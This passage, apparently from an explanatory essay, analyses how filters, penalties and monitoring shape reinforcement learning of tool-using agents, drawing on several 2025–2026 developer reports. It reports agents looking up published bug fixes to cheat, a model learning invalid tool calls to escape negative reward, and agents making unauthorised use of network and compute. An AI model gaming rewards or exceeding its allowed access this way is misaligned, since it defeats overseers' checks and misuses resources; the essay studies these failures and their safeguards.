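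Refusing a forbidden call doesn't by itself lower the reward. In the group-based method, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an agent makes a forbidden call, receives an error message and then solves the task in a permitted way, the update makes the forbidden call more likely too. If the call doesn't affect the agent's chance of success, these updates cancel on average, but training doesn't discourage the call.

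The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using both a filter and a penalty to train a model for programming tasks. Agents could sometimes look up the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Cutting off network access would have prevented this, but the agents needed it to install software and read documentation. The developers instead blocked calls that combined a link to the code repository with a command for network access, and told the agent what was forbidden. Separately, they penalised the tokens of malformed tool calls directly, so that these calls were discouraged even when the final result was good.

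The developers inspected the agents' records by hand and found that the final version of the blocker had effectively eliminated this kind of cheating. They had needed to improve it because new ways to cheat emerged later in training. The Road Runner agent had similarly found a gap in its filter after millions of frames. The inspection did not measure the blocker's effect on learning, which would require training the same model with and without it.

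Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes a case where discarding examples with invalid tool calls distorted learning. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on interactions with real users. At first, the company discarded every example that contained an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

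The policy gradient can explain the broken calls without assuming that the model had a plan. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and each failure lowers the probability of making such an attempt again. With a softmax, that probability goes to the other outputs, which included broken calls, and no update lowered the probability of those. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. An action filter could cause the same problem if the learner discarded every episode in which the filter intervened.

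Discarding failures carries less risk when the model learns from recorded examples instead of rewards, because there is no negative reward for it to avoid. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME model, describes such a stage before reinforcement learning. Training ignores the tokens of any step in which a tool call failed, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the failure.

A penalty can also miss unsafe tool calls if it detects them by their format. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for making no tool call in response to a malicious request, and they detected calls by the markers around them. With this reward alone, the model could still attempt a call without the markers, so the researchers trained a classifier to check whether the answer was a refusal.

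*LEANGUARD* (2026) compares already trained agents with and without a filter that checks their tool calls against rules written in Lean, a proof-checking language. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the filter and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the filter refused without explanation, success fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of the filter with explanations varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5. An explanation can help the agent choose a permitted call, much as information about nearby obstacles helped the humanoid robots. The comparison does not show whether training with the filter would reduce the loss further.

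### Developers' accounts of unsafe actions

*Let It Flow* reports that, during reinforcement learning, agents made unauthorised use of Alibaba's network and computing resources without being prompted to. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, after a security incident and early signs that an upcoming model might have critical cyber capabilities.

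These accounts show that unsafe actions can occur during training, even with ordinary task prompts. Alibaba's evidence is fairly direct, because the team matched the times of security alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code. This shows that the agent took the actions, but not why. One possible cause is random sampling. If a model makes a forbidden call once in 100,000 calls, a training run with 10 million calls will contain about 100 of them, even if the model learns nothing. The reward may also have made such actions more likely as training went on, or the model may have picked up the behaviour from its earlier training on text.

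*Let It Flow* attributes the actions to the use of tools under reinforcement learning and reports that the alerts were intermittent, with no clear pattern over time. This could reflect either rare random samples or a learned behaviour that only certain tasks trigger. To tell these apart, a developer could freeze the model at several points in training and run each version many times on the same tasks in a sealed environment. A constant rate of unsafe actions would suggest that they came from sampling an existing tendency, while a rising rate would suggest that training had encouraged them.

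The OpenAI incident is even weaker evidence about exploration. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, it happened during an internal evaluation of the models' cyber abilities. An evaluation doesn't normally update the model, so the agent was not exploring to learn, although earlier training may have shaped its behaviour. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, describes further cases that OpenAI disclosed, but these came from a mixture of training and evaluation.

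OpenAI's new safeguards differ in how they could affect learning. Network isolation makes forbidden connections fail, so it works as a filter in the environment. Monitoring happens after the action, so it can prevent further harm but doesn't correct the action that raised the alarm. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then pause the run unless they can rule out a real problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and says that securing its research environments caused great delays. It does not report whether the restrictions changed how well the models learned.
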